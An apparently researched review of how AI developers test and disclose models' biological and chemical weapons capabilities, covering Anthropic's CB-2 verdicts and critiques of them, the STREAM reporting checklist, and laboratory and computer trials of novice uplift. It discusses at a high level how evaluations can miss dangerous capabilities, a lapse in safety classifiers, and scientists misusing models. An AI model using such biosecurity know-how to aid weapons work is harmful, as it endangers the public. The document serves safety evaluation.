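Classifiers don't prevent misuse of a stolen model. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 security for Mythos 5 and acknowledged that a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting the model's biological capabilities without the safeguards. It didn't think states were prioritising such attempts. A CB-2 verdict might not have required better security, since Anthropic's policy commits it only to protections at least as strong as those for CB-1. But states are among the actors best able to assemble the well-resourced teams that CB-2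 describes, so a mistaken verdict could matter most for the risk of state theft.

### MCNAIR's review of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic judged in September that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of the CB-2 threshold. MCNAIR reviewed this decision on LessWrong the same month, comparing each kind of test with the conclusion and estimating some costs that Anthropic hadn't published. It agreed that the model probably doesn't cross the threshold, but thought the evaluation was too shallow to rely on for more powerful models.

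MCNAIR's main complaint was that the verdict depended on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. If Anthropic still used its rule from April, all three would have had to give the top mark for chemistry alone to count as a sign of CB-2. MCNAIR wanted more experts, and more automated tests because expert reviews may become too slow as models improve.

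Expert judgment may be the best evidence available. Mythos Preview had already passed many of Anthropic's automated tests, so those tests could no longer show that a newer model fell short. Several experts independently noticed a model accepting a bad premise and building an elaborate plan on it, which an automated test is unlikely to reveal. Such agreement is stronger evidence than the average of a dozen ratings.

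The ratings are harder to interpret. If the model seems most helpful to people who know least about a subject, leading virologists will tend to rate its virology answers low, and immunologists may rate the same answers higher. Anthropic could reduce this problem by mixing the model's advice with advice from human specialists without telling the raters which was which. OpenAI did something similar when it asked biologists to compare o1-preview's answers with those of human experts.

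MCNAIR also suspected weak elicitation in one of the automated tests, in which people and models analyse and design RNA sequences. People had two to three hours, while the model had two hours and a million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), which MCNAIR priced at $50. MCNAIR estimated that people got 2 to 10 times as many resources, but its own figures give a higher ratio. It put a researcher's pay at $150 to $250 an hour, so each person's time would cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens. Including the cost of the model's hardware would lower the ratio slightly.

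The exact ratio matters little, because a well-funded attacker wouldn't stop at $50. There is some evidence that a larger allowance would help. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5 two million tokens, 24 hours and the graded reports of eight earlier attempts, its results improved on most measures, though the earlier reports may have helped more than the extra tokens. However, Mythos 5 had already outscored 90% of the human participants at predicting how sequences would behave. Its score on this test isn't what kept it below CB-2, so better elicitation would probably not have changed the verdict.

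MCNAIR made a small mistake when it criticised Anthropic for not developing new automated tests for CB-2. It said the most recent was the RNA test, from a May 28 system card, but Anthropic had already described that test in the April card for Mythos Preview. MCNAIR may have confused it with the June card's test about a harmless virus used in gene therapy. The criticism is still reasonable, since neither test was new in September.

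Anthropic had given outsiders a version of Mythos 5.1 to test for other risks, but MCNAIR was most concerned that it had disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological capabilities. Such access can change what a reviewer can conclude. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, saw unpublished material when it reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August Risk Report, which covers biological weapons, but didn't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought it should at least do so next time.

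## What the reports leave out and outsiders cannot check

MCNAIR could question the number of experts behind the Mythos 5.1 verdict because Anthropic had published enough for outsiders to estimate it. Most other critics also started from a published group size, score or threshold. When a developer publishes none of these, critics have much less to work with, so some researchers have studied what the reports leave out.

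Outsiders can fill some of the gaps. Google DeepMind left expert scores off its Gemini 2.5 Pro chart, but anyone could find them in published papers. However, the public has no access to the rubric for the Claude Opus 4 uplift trial.

### Eight developers compared

In June 2025, Ho and Berg searched the latest model cards of eight AI developers for biology tests. They counted any release for which the developer gave even a line or two on its methods and results. Four of the eight developers had published nothing about whether they ran such tests.

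| Developer | Biology tests in the latest card | Benchmarks among them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 5 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 2 |
| Meta | Not specified, apart from a mention of red-teaming | Unknown |
| xAI, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek | None published | None published |

Ho and Berg's benchmark shares of 40%, 80% and 50% come from these small counts, so a single test can change them considerably. The shares also depend on how tests are grouped. Ho and Berg counted the four parts of LAB-Bench that Anthropic reported as one benchmark. Counting each part separately would raise Anthropic's share from 40% to 54% (7 of 13 tests).

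The published benchmarks were the easiest tests to judge, because their makers usually provide sample questions. For most other tests, Ho and Berg felt they could do little more than take the developer's word.

Anthropic may have kept its rubric private to avoid spreading dangerous knowledge, a reason Ho and Berg accept as probably valid in part. But Anthropic also left out the range of possible scores in the uplift trial. Knowing that a plan can score at most 100% wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, yet without that fact readers can't be certain that a fivefold gain was impossible. In the o3 card, OpenAI described biological red-teaming of the model's safeguards but didn't say whether the red-teamers were experts, which seems just as harmless to disclose.

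So information hazards can't explain every omission, but the other omissions weren't necessarily deliberate. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies produce these reports on aggressive commercial schedules, with work from several teams and outside testers. A missing score range could easily be an oversight. Ho and Berg suggest that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, because a worrying result brings extra safeguards and delays. That incentive is a good reason to want more than the developer's word, even though it isn't evidence of misconduct.

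Private tests also make it hard to compare companies. Ho and Berg thought OpenAI's o4-mini was broadly as capable as Opus 4, but nobody knew how well people would have done using it in Anthropic's uplift trial. Outside bodies such as RAND and the UK's AI Security Institute test models from several developers, but they had published results only occasionally, and sometimes without naming the models.

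Some developers now publish more about their biology tests. Anthropic described its tests in several paragraphs in the Claude 3 card and in more than ten pages in the Claude 4 card, and its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 has about 16 pages on chemical and biological tests. Meta gave almost no detail about Llama 4 but describes its tests in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), though it keeps the questions closest to real weapons work private. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote a shorter biology section for o3 in spring 2025 than it had for o1.

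### What STREAM requires

A longer report is more useful only if it includes the right details. In August 2025 McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a checklist of those details, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Version 1, which still seems to be the current one, covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks. It has 28 criteria: three on how a test relates to a real threat, nine on how its makers built and graded it, three on elicitation, three on the model's results, five on comparisons with people, and five on the conclusions.

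A developer gets half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and a full point for meeting all of it. For example, a developer that used only part of a published test gets half a point for stating how many questions it used. For the full point, it must also give the size of the original test and explain how it chose the questions. Those details might have kept Righetti from miscounting the cloning questions.

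Another criterion is whether the report states which scores would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether the developer decided this before running the test. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of an invented laboratory test on which science undergraduates score 60%. Before testing, the developer registers with an outside body that a model score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting skills. A score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence for those skills and would lead to further testing.

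All of this has to be in the card itself. If FutureHouse has published an expert score and the developer doesn't repeat it, the developer gets no credit. This rule lets readers find all the evidence in one place, but a developer gets the same mark for leaving out a published score as for leaving out information that readers can't find anywhere else.

A developer can withhold a sensitive detail without losing credit if the card includes an independent body's statement about it. For example, if a developer won't publish its marking guide, a government AI institute could read the guide, mark a sample of answers, and report how often it agreed with the developer's graders. The public would then have some evidence of whether the guide works without seeing it.

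STREAM measures only how well developers report their tests. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a developer could comply fully while describing a badly flawed test, and that nobody should use the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

### Three cards graded

Reed and colleagues, who had all helped to write STREAM, applied it in October 2025 to the cards for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them independently compared the card with each criterion and wrote down their reasons, but only one made the first assessment of the Gemini card. All three then met to settle disagreements, taking a majority vote in a few cases. They considered the companies' objections before deciding the final grades. A spreadsheet accompanying the paper gives the details.

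Together, the three cards at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria and fully met eight. (The total is probably 23 rather than 28 because some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading.) The descriptions of individual tests met fewer. OpenAI's description of ProtocolQA at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, and its description of a test with long written answers met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

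The developers had left out different things, even when they used versions of the same test, as the first two rows show for VCT:

| Item | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human score on VCT | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labelled margin of error on VCT | No | No | Yes |
| Example question from any of the benchmarks | No | No | No |
| Results that would have overturned the conclusion | No | No | No |

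None of the cards met the remaining seven criteria, which included example questions, a full account of elicitation, and results that would have overturned the conclusion. The last is especially important because if no result could have changed the verdict, readers gain little from knowing how carefully the developer ran the tests. Anthropic had published thresholds for individual tests but hadn't explained how they combined, so readers couldn't tell whether a model that crossed three of ten thresholds would have needed stronger safeguards.

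Reed and colleagues would accept a public list of results that would suggest a higher risk. They don't demand a binding formula, and the developer could revise the list as it learned more. That seems reasonable. A developer may have good grounds for weighing the evidence as a whole, but it can still describe in advance which results would worry it.

Anthropic's 33 questions about biological weapons show why an example question would help. According to the card, they test knowledge of such weapons and of particular steps in making them. Reed and colleagues couldn't tell whether a model had to recall facts or work out a plan, or whether it could pass with a general summary instead of precise technical detail. Opus 4's 17 wins over the experts would be little evidence of danger if the questions only required facts that are easy to look up, but more worrying if they required planning.

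One question can't represent all 33, so a developer gets full credit only if it also states how typical the example is. McCaslin and colleagues print a model answer with the organism and every technical step blanked out. Readers can still see what kind of task it is, how long the answer was and that the question was about average in difficulty. OpenAI had already published redacted questions with its GPT-4 study in 2024, so the idea is practical.

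The critics were inconsistent about one card. McCaslin and colleagues cited OpenAI's open-ended version of ProtocolQA as their example of a poorly explained change to a published test. Two months later, Reed and colleagues praised OpenAI for explaining the same change very clearly.

The grades also have limits. Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed cards available, so the industry as a whole would probably have scored lower. They didn't grade uplift trials or red-teaming, which STREAM doesn't cover but which mattered a great deal in Anthropic's decisions. Counting criteria also gives the number of questions the same weight as the prompts, although readers can sometimes find the number of questions elsewhere and can almost never find the prompts.

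### What newer reports add

Anthropic has since closed some of these gaps. Its April 2026 card for Mythos Preview specified which expert ratings would have pointed to CB-2. The Mythos 5.1 card states that results come from the final version of the model unless otherwise noted, and each section identifies the configuration tested.

In the Claude Opus 5.5 card, published on September 22, Anthropic argues that the model falls short of CB-2 partly because it did not improve on several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. That argument would not work for a model without those weaknesses, so Anthropic comes close to naming a result that would overturn its verdict. But the card's summary doesn't specify how many of the weaknesses a model would have to overcome, or by how much.

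Google DeepMind now also reports on an intermediate threshold. According to *BioTIER* (2026), a paper about a benchmark that measures which biology questions models refuse, Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the company's critical threshold for CBRN weapons but reached its "alert threshold". This tells readers more than if the company had said only that the model was below the critical threshold.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives fuller detail on its benchmarks. It names the tests and explains how they were scored. Beam's developer, which rates the model's effect on biological weapons risk as limited, ran each automated benchmark in full three times. On several tests it also recorded refusals separately from wrong answers, so readers won't mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

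### Errors that leave no trace

Public readers would miss some mistakes, such as a faulty marking guide, even in a card that met every STREAM criterion. Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions correctly, but the guide rejects correct answers to 15% of the questions, spread evenly over the test. The model then scores 76.5%, and readers can't distinguish it from a weaker model marked with a sound guide. A human baseline would give a hint, because experts marked with the same guide would also score suspiciously low. A guide can also be too generous, for instance by rewarding long answers, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

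Automatic scoring can also fail because of how answers are formatted. Beam's developer removes dollar signs from some answers before scoring them, because they would otherwise make the model look less capable. Meta found that two of its models sometimes gave badly formatted answers to multiple-choice questions, so it used another language model to extract their choices. Readers know about these faults only because the developers disclosed them, and a developer that missed one would publish a score that was too low.

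Irrelevant test questions can hide a change in the capability that matters. Imagine a test of 100 questions, of which only 30 concern steps that an attacker would find difficult. If a new model raises its score on those 30 from 40% to 80% and stays at 40% on the rest, its total goes from 40% to 52%. The developer could accurately report a modest improvement even though the score on the difficult steps had doubled. Someone who could read all the questions might notice this, but a single example wouldn't show how many of them concern difficult steps.

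Weak elicitation is even harder to check from a document. Stein-Perlman and MCNAIR both suspected it, but neither could measure it from the published details. Meta reports that its models' scores varied somewhat with the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) and the tools they could use. Even if a developer published every prompt, an outsider would still have to try better ones on a version of the model without safeguards, which is rarely public.

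Readers also can't see tests that the developer ran but didn't report. Suppose a model is so close to a threshold that each of eight tests has an even chance of giving a reassuring result. If the tests are independent, at least four will be reassuring about 64% of the time. The developer could then publish four reassuring results and omit the other tests, and readers would see no sign of concern. Checking the model card against STREAM wouldn't reveal the omission, because STREAM applies only to the tests in the card.

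There is no public evidence that an AI developer has hidden biology results like this. McCaslin and colleagues note that in general AI testing, companies have done something milder by trying several versions of a model to do well on a particular benchmark. They suggest that something similar could happen with safety tests. They also note that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for years. If a developer registered its planned tests with an outside body, that body would notice if one went unreported.

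Better organisation of the public record won't reveal what the reports leave out. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a tool that gathers published AI test results into a common format, and acknowledges that the tool covers only what can be derived from the published record. The tool also doesn't determine whether a score meets a safety threshold.

Errors outside the tests can be just as invisible to outsiders. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed real-time classifiers among its protections and rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The lapse Constantin reported, in which those classifiers didn't run on the contractors' platforms, was still going on at the time.

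### The case for withholding and the case for disclosure

The questions in a good weapons test reveal which steps experts consider difficult, even without the marking guide. Redaction is less effective if a specialist can guess the missing text, or if readers can combine small details from several model cards. Some facts are dangerous mainly because they direct attackers to an idea they might have overlooked, which McCaslin and colleagues call an attention hazard. Publishing detailed elicitation methods could help people get more out of a model than its developer intended. Publishing too much is also harder to correct than publishing too little, because a developer can't take back what it has released.

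Developers have recent evidence that some people with relevant skills may be looking for such help. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports five cases from September 2026 in which working scientists used the company's models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic banned the accounts but couldn't say that the scientists intended harm. If a company can't determine a user's intentions after investigating the account, it can't vet everyone who downloads a system card. But these cases involved the models, and they don't show that anyone has learned anything dangerous from a card.

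But withholding details also hides mistakes. Outsiders spotted the apparent 125% requirement in the Opus 4 card within about three weeks of the numbers becoming public. Governments may rely on the results, and other developers can learn from a well-described test. The argument about irreversibility also supports disclosure when a developer releases a model for anyone to download, because the developer can't recall the model if somebody later finds an error in the tests.

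These arguments mostly apply to different details. Nobody has offered a convincing security reason to hide the range of a score, what a ± sign means, the number of graders and how often they agreed, or the result that would have changed the verdict. Complete question sets and marking guides for weapons tests should stay private. Exact prompts are a harder case because they may have commercial value and may help attackers, but they are among the best evidence of whether the developer tried hard enough. Publishing a single redacted question seems worth the small risk in most cases and would hardly contaminate later training data.

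A reviewer can attest to the private details only if it has enough access and independence. SecureBio discloses which versions of a model it could test and whether it received funding, and promises to state publicly if its access was insufficient. It accepts no money that depends on the results. These rules guard against financial conflicts better than they guard against a reviewer's attachment to its own tests. SecureBio helped develop Anthropic's long virology tasks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), so someone else should check the marking guide for those tasks.

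METR could check Anthropic's argument about automated research because it had access to unpublished material. MCNAIR calls for a similar review in biology, by an assessor who sees all the private data behind the verdict and gets answers to follow-up questions. Even such a review might not have exposed the missing classifiers. To discover that they were missing, a reviewer would have had to send a test query through the contractors' platform and see whether it was blocked.

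## Whether written tests say anything about laboratory work

Even with every question and marking guide, a reviewer would know only how well models and people perform on written tests. Some critics think developers overstate the risk for this reason. Making a biological weapon takes laboratory work, and good written advice may be little use to someone who has never handled living cells. Two trials published in February 2026 compared novices with and without AI models. Those with models answered far more hard biology questions correctly, but in a laboratory they completed the main tasks no more often.

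### The case that developers overstate the risk

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, December 2024) reviewed the public evidence and appeared at the 2025 FAccT conference. Its 13 co-authors included academics and policy researchers, but also employees of Cohere and Mistral, which sell language models. They asked whether anyone had a sound account of how AI would increase biological risk (a threat model) and a robust way to test it.

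They considered two threat models. In the first, a language model helps an attacker find information and plan. In the second, specialised tools trained on biological data, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, help someone design a harmful agent. For the first threat model, they found only four studies with human participants. The earliest was an exercise in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots.

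| Study | Participants | Internet-only control group | Result, according to Peppin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student exercise, 2023 | 9–12 | No | Potential for uplift |
| RAND red-team study, 2024 | 45 | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, 2024 | 100 | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| Anthropic's Claude 3 trial, 2024 | Not published | Yes | Minor uplift, significance unclear |

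The student exercise couldn't show uplift, because nobody measured what the students would have found with a search engine. Gryphon Scientific worked on all three of the others, so they are less independent than they look.

Peppin and colleagues concluded that public language models did not meaningfully increase the risk that someone could plan and carry out an attack, compared with the internet. Their table doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because small trials without a significant result, like OpenAI's, don't show that there is no effect. They also wrote that every study with an internet comparison had found a non-significant increase, but their table lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear.

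Peppin and colleagues make a better point about the later stages of an attack. An attacker who has found the information still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. They knew of no experiment that connected better access to information with success at any later stage. The lack of such evidence left as large a gap in the case for safety as in the case for danger.

Peppin and colleagues also found the evidence on specialised tools thin. Several studies had shown that AlphaFold's predictions were less useful in drug design than experimentally measured structures, and Peppin's group took such shortcomings to mean that the tools posed limited danger at the time.

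They recommended that researchers study the whole chain from intention to harm, not only a model's knowledge, and concentrate on models built for biology. They also recommended that policymakers support precise threat models and realistic, well-controlled experiments before requiring tests. The advice to concentrate on biology models has held up worst, because within a year four developers were treating general-purpose models as possibly dangerous.

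### Hands-on skill and equipment

Ho and Berg discussed two of the sceptics' objections in June 2025. One concerns tacit knowledge, especially the kind people learn with their hands. A multiple-choice question can't test whether someone can keep a cell culture free of contamination, and neither can a written plan like those in Anthropic's Opus 4 trial. The other concerns infrastructure. Virologists point out that a suitable laboratory is expensive to set up and hard to acquire without attracting attention.

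Ho and Berg thought both objections had some force but didn't rule out the risk. They noted that expert virologists don't seem to consider manual skill much more important than the other obstacles. Some tacit knowledge can also be put into words, and VCT covers part of it. As for equipment, many people already have access to a laboratory, and an attacker might not need one as well equipped as the virologists describe.

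The reply about equipment partly concerns a different group from the novices described in the developers' lower thresholds. Most people with access to a virology laboratory have some training, and they may need less help from a model, or a different kind of help. The reply about manual skill was a judgment about what experts emphasise, and Ho and Berg accepted that only physical experiments could settle it.

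### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported Active Site's blinded trial, the first large experiment of this kind. Earlier hands-on studies were short or involved ten people at most. Righetti, one of the paper's two senior authors, had previously criticised OpenAI's use of written tests for o1-preview.

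The participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training and four hours of instruction in using language models, but nobody taught them the laboratory techniques or told them which supplies to use.

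The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers. They included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, whose scores on written tests had caused much of the concern in 2025. The trial therefore comes close to a direct check of whether those scores predict laboratory work.

Participants worked on five tasks, three of which formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus of a type commonly used in gene therapy. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues named completion of all three as their main outcome.

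| Outcome | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |

The number of people who finished the core sequence differed by one between the two groups, and the 95% interval for the ratio of their completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If two more people with models had finished, their group would have been ahead.

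The trial had too few people to reliably detect a difference when successes were so rare. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they calculate that they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2% with a two-sided test at the 0.05 level.

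Even with only nine successes, the result can rule out a high success rate among novices with models. Experts and professional forecasters had predicted that 27% of them would complete the sequence. If that had been the true rate, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes among 77 people would be far below one in 10,000. The result is hard to reconcile with a true rate above about 12%. So under these conditions, the models of mid-2025 didn't enable even a quarter of novices to do the work.

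In the internet group, five people with almost no experience completed all three tasks in eight weeks without AI, and more than half of the group learned to grow cells. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. These results count against the strongest version of the hands-on objection, though the novices had a laboratory and supplies that an attacker would have to obtain.

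### Signs of a modest benefit

People with models did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest gain was in cell culture, which they completed about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. But this was one of several secondary comparisons, and the result for all participants narrowly missed significance.

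Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. On 21 of them, the completion rate was higher in the group with AI models than in the group without. This count is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody reaches a late step without completing the earlier ones. A statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that access to AI helped people get further.

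After the trial showed how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues chose to combine the data from all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis, which starts with a range of possible effects and revises it using the results. They estimated that a novice with AI models was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as one without, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes both a moderate loss and a meaningful gain. The estimate is the most informative number in the paper, but it did not come from the planned test.

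A gain of 1.4 times on one task could also compound over a longer project. If a project had three independent tasks and models made success at each 1.42 times as likely, completing all three would be 2.9 times as likely. In the same analysis, the estimated ratio for the whole core sequence was only 1.32, which shows no sign of compounding, but the uncertainty is wide.

### What critics have said about the trial

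Some of the trial's conditions probably made success easier than it would be for an attacker. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA task and let participants do the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. Other conditions made success harder, because an attacker could work for more than eight weeks, study in the evenings and care much more about the result. Ho and Berg had predicted most of these problems before the trial started.

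Participants may also have used the models badly. In an essay for METR (2026), Righetti pointed out that 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. The trial gives little support for the idea that more practice would help, since participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that some of the skill is easier to learn by watching.

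The most detailed criticism came from researchers at SecureBio and RAND in November. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went through the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Before doing any physical work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer.

According to the original analysis, 56 of the 77 people with models had requested the correct materials, yet only 12 produced the required DNA. Manual skill explains less of this gap than it first appeared to, because many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that just 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The 12 successes are 41% of those 29 people, compared with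 21% of the 56.

That 41% may overstate the novices' manual skill, because people careful enough to choose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. The figures also can't show whether the models helped, since they cover only the group that had access to them. Hong and colleagues had already reported that models often recommended the wrong materials for this task. Even so, the reanalysis weakens the simplest reading of the trial, in which the models gave good advice and beginners lacked the manual skill to follow it.

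If many participants failed because of bad written advice, a better written test might have predicted the failure, which complicates the argument against written tests. Such a test would use the vague questions that beginners ask instead of questions written by experts. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models did much worse with poor prompts, and that 2026 models no longer made several of the important mistakes. They expect a new trial could find more uplift. SecureBio builds written tests, so it has some stake in this conclusion, but a new trial could check it.

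### Large gains on a computer

The other February trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), was done entirely on computers. It compared novices with and without access to models on eight sets of biology tasks relevant to both medicine and weapons. Most of the researchers worked at the data company Scale AI or at SecureBio.

Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and psychology answered the written questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, each typically did one long coding task under one of the two conditions. Time limits ranged from 1.5 to 13 hours per task.

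| | Laboratory trial | Computer trial |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 153 | 57 |
| Models | Leading models of mid-2025 | Mostly the same models |
| Measure of success | Physical samples that met a standard | Correct answers, designs and code |
| Internet only | 6.6% completed the core sequence | About 5% accuracy |
| With models | 5.2% completed the core sequence | Over 17% accuracy |

In their headline result, Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They label the interval as one for an odds ratio, and the accuracy figures are consistent with that. Accuracy rose from 5% to a little over 17%, a factor of about 3.5, while the odds rose by a factor of about four. The gain is large either way, but the headline somewhat overstates it.

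On VCT, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, above the experts' 22%. Models helped on seven of the eight sets. On the eighth, a long virology task, both groups received the key scientific paper and did about equally well. Models alone often outscored the novices using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49.2% and the assisted novices 25.3%.

The results on all the written questions come from just ten people, some of whom may have tested language models before. Most were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues cite this as a reason to think nobody cheated, but it may also have lowered the control scores. Someone without a model had to work hard for a small chance of solving a virology problem, while someone with one could copy its answer.

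### Why both results can be right

The obvious explanation is that a correct answer is all a computer task requires, while a laboratory task still has to be carried out by hand. In the bicycle example, a model could triple an amateur's score on the repair quiz without making the amateur any better at doing the repairs.

The difficulty of the physical work can't be the whole explanation, though, because it lowers the success rate both with and without a model's help and doesn't by itself remove the relative gain. Suppose a model triples the chance that a novice makes a correct plan, from 20% to 60%, and 10% of people with a correct plan can carry it out. Completion would then rise from 2% to 6%, which is still a factor of three. But the gain would be much harder to detect because so few people finish.

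Internet access also helped more with the laboratory tasks than it does with the VCT. The answers to VCT questions are hard to find online, so a control group will almost certainly score low. The laboratory tasks used standard techniques with plenty of instructional videos, and participants could try again after a failure. Most of the internet group managed cell culture, which left less room for a model to help.

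The choice of statistic widens the contrast further. In cell culture, models raised the success rate by 13.5 percentage points, which is a factor of 1.25 but an odds ratio of about 1.8. It is fairer to compare the computer trial's 4.16 with 1.8 than with 1.25, and the computer gains are then larger by about a factor of two instead of three.

Finally, people used the models differently in the two trials. On the computer tasks they could submit a model's answer, and Zhang and colleagues found that heavier reliance on the model correlated with better scores. In the laboratory, relying on wrong advice could waste several days. The results of one trial therefore don't predict those of the other very well, and a developer can't convert a benchmark score into a number of successful experiments.

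### How developers and biosecurity groups read the gap

In a passage that Ho and Berg quote from the Claude Opus 4 system card, Anthropic admitted that it wasn't sure how uplift in a test translated into real uplift. The company said it relied on a probabilistic model for its best estimates and had funded longer studies of laboratory skills. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers founded, helped fund the trial by Hong and colleagues. It had a representative on the advisory board but, according to the paper, no authority over the design.

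Despite the laboratory result, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 High and Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. This is reasonable, since these models were about a year newer than those in the trial. Righetti argued that companies should have safeguards ready before a trial shows that they need them.

He still thought the trial should lower people's estimates of the risk from the models it tested, and some forecasters revised theirs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk converged after respondents saw the result. They had also seen one another's forecasts, so the trial may not be the only cause of the convergence. The respondents predicted that a future trial showing fivefold uplift would coincide with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

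SecureBio agrees that harm in biology requires physical work, unlike harm from a cyberattack, but it still treats rising benchmark scores as a key sign of how models are developing. A reader commenting on its article asked how anyone would prove that a higher score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory.

Computer tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *ABC-Bench*, one of the benchmarks in the computer trial, includes writing instructions for a laboratory robot. The paper *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that a real robot ran a model's instructions three times and joined the intended pieces of DNA each time. The model had done worse in simulation, probably because it didn't always check its own work there, whereas the researchers running the robot sent it error messages until the instructions worked. Three successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate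 as low as 37%. Still, a robot does replace some of the manual skill that sceptics emphasise, for people who have access to one.

Benchmark designers now state their tests' limits more openly. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), an October paper on planning DNA experiments, acknowledges that the benchmark doesn't directly measure whether models improve laboratory results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because tests built from published figures may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. Both are closer to practice than a multiple-choice quiz, but neither tests novices doing laboratory work.

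As of early November, nobody seems to have published a laboratory uplift trial with 2026 models, and Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as future work. Righetti would like to see one about every six months. AI companies released four leading models while the first trial was running. That trial cost $1.9 million, which he compares with an estimated $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. He thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money.

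The next trial might need fewer than 640 people. Hong and colleagues suggest giving participants more time, which should let more of them finish. If 20% of an internet group completed the work, about 80 people in each group would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. A trial of that size would be roughly as large as the one they have already run.
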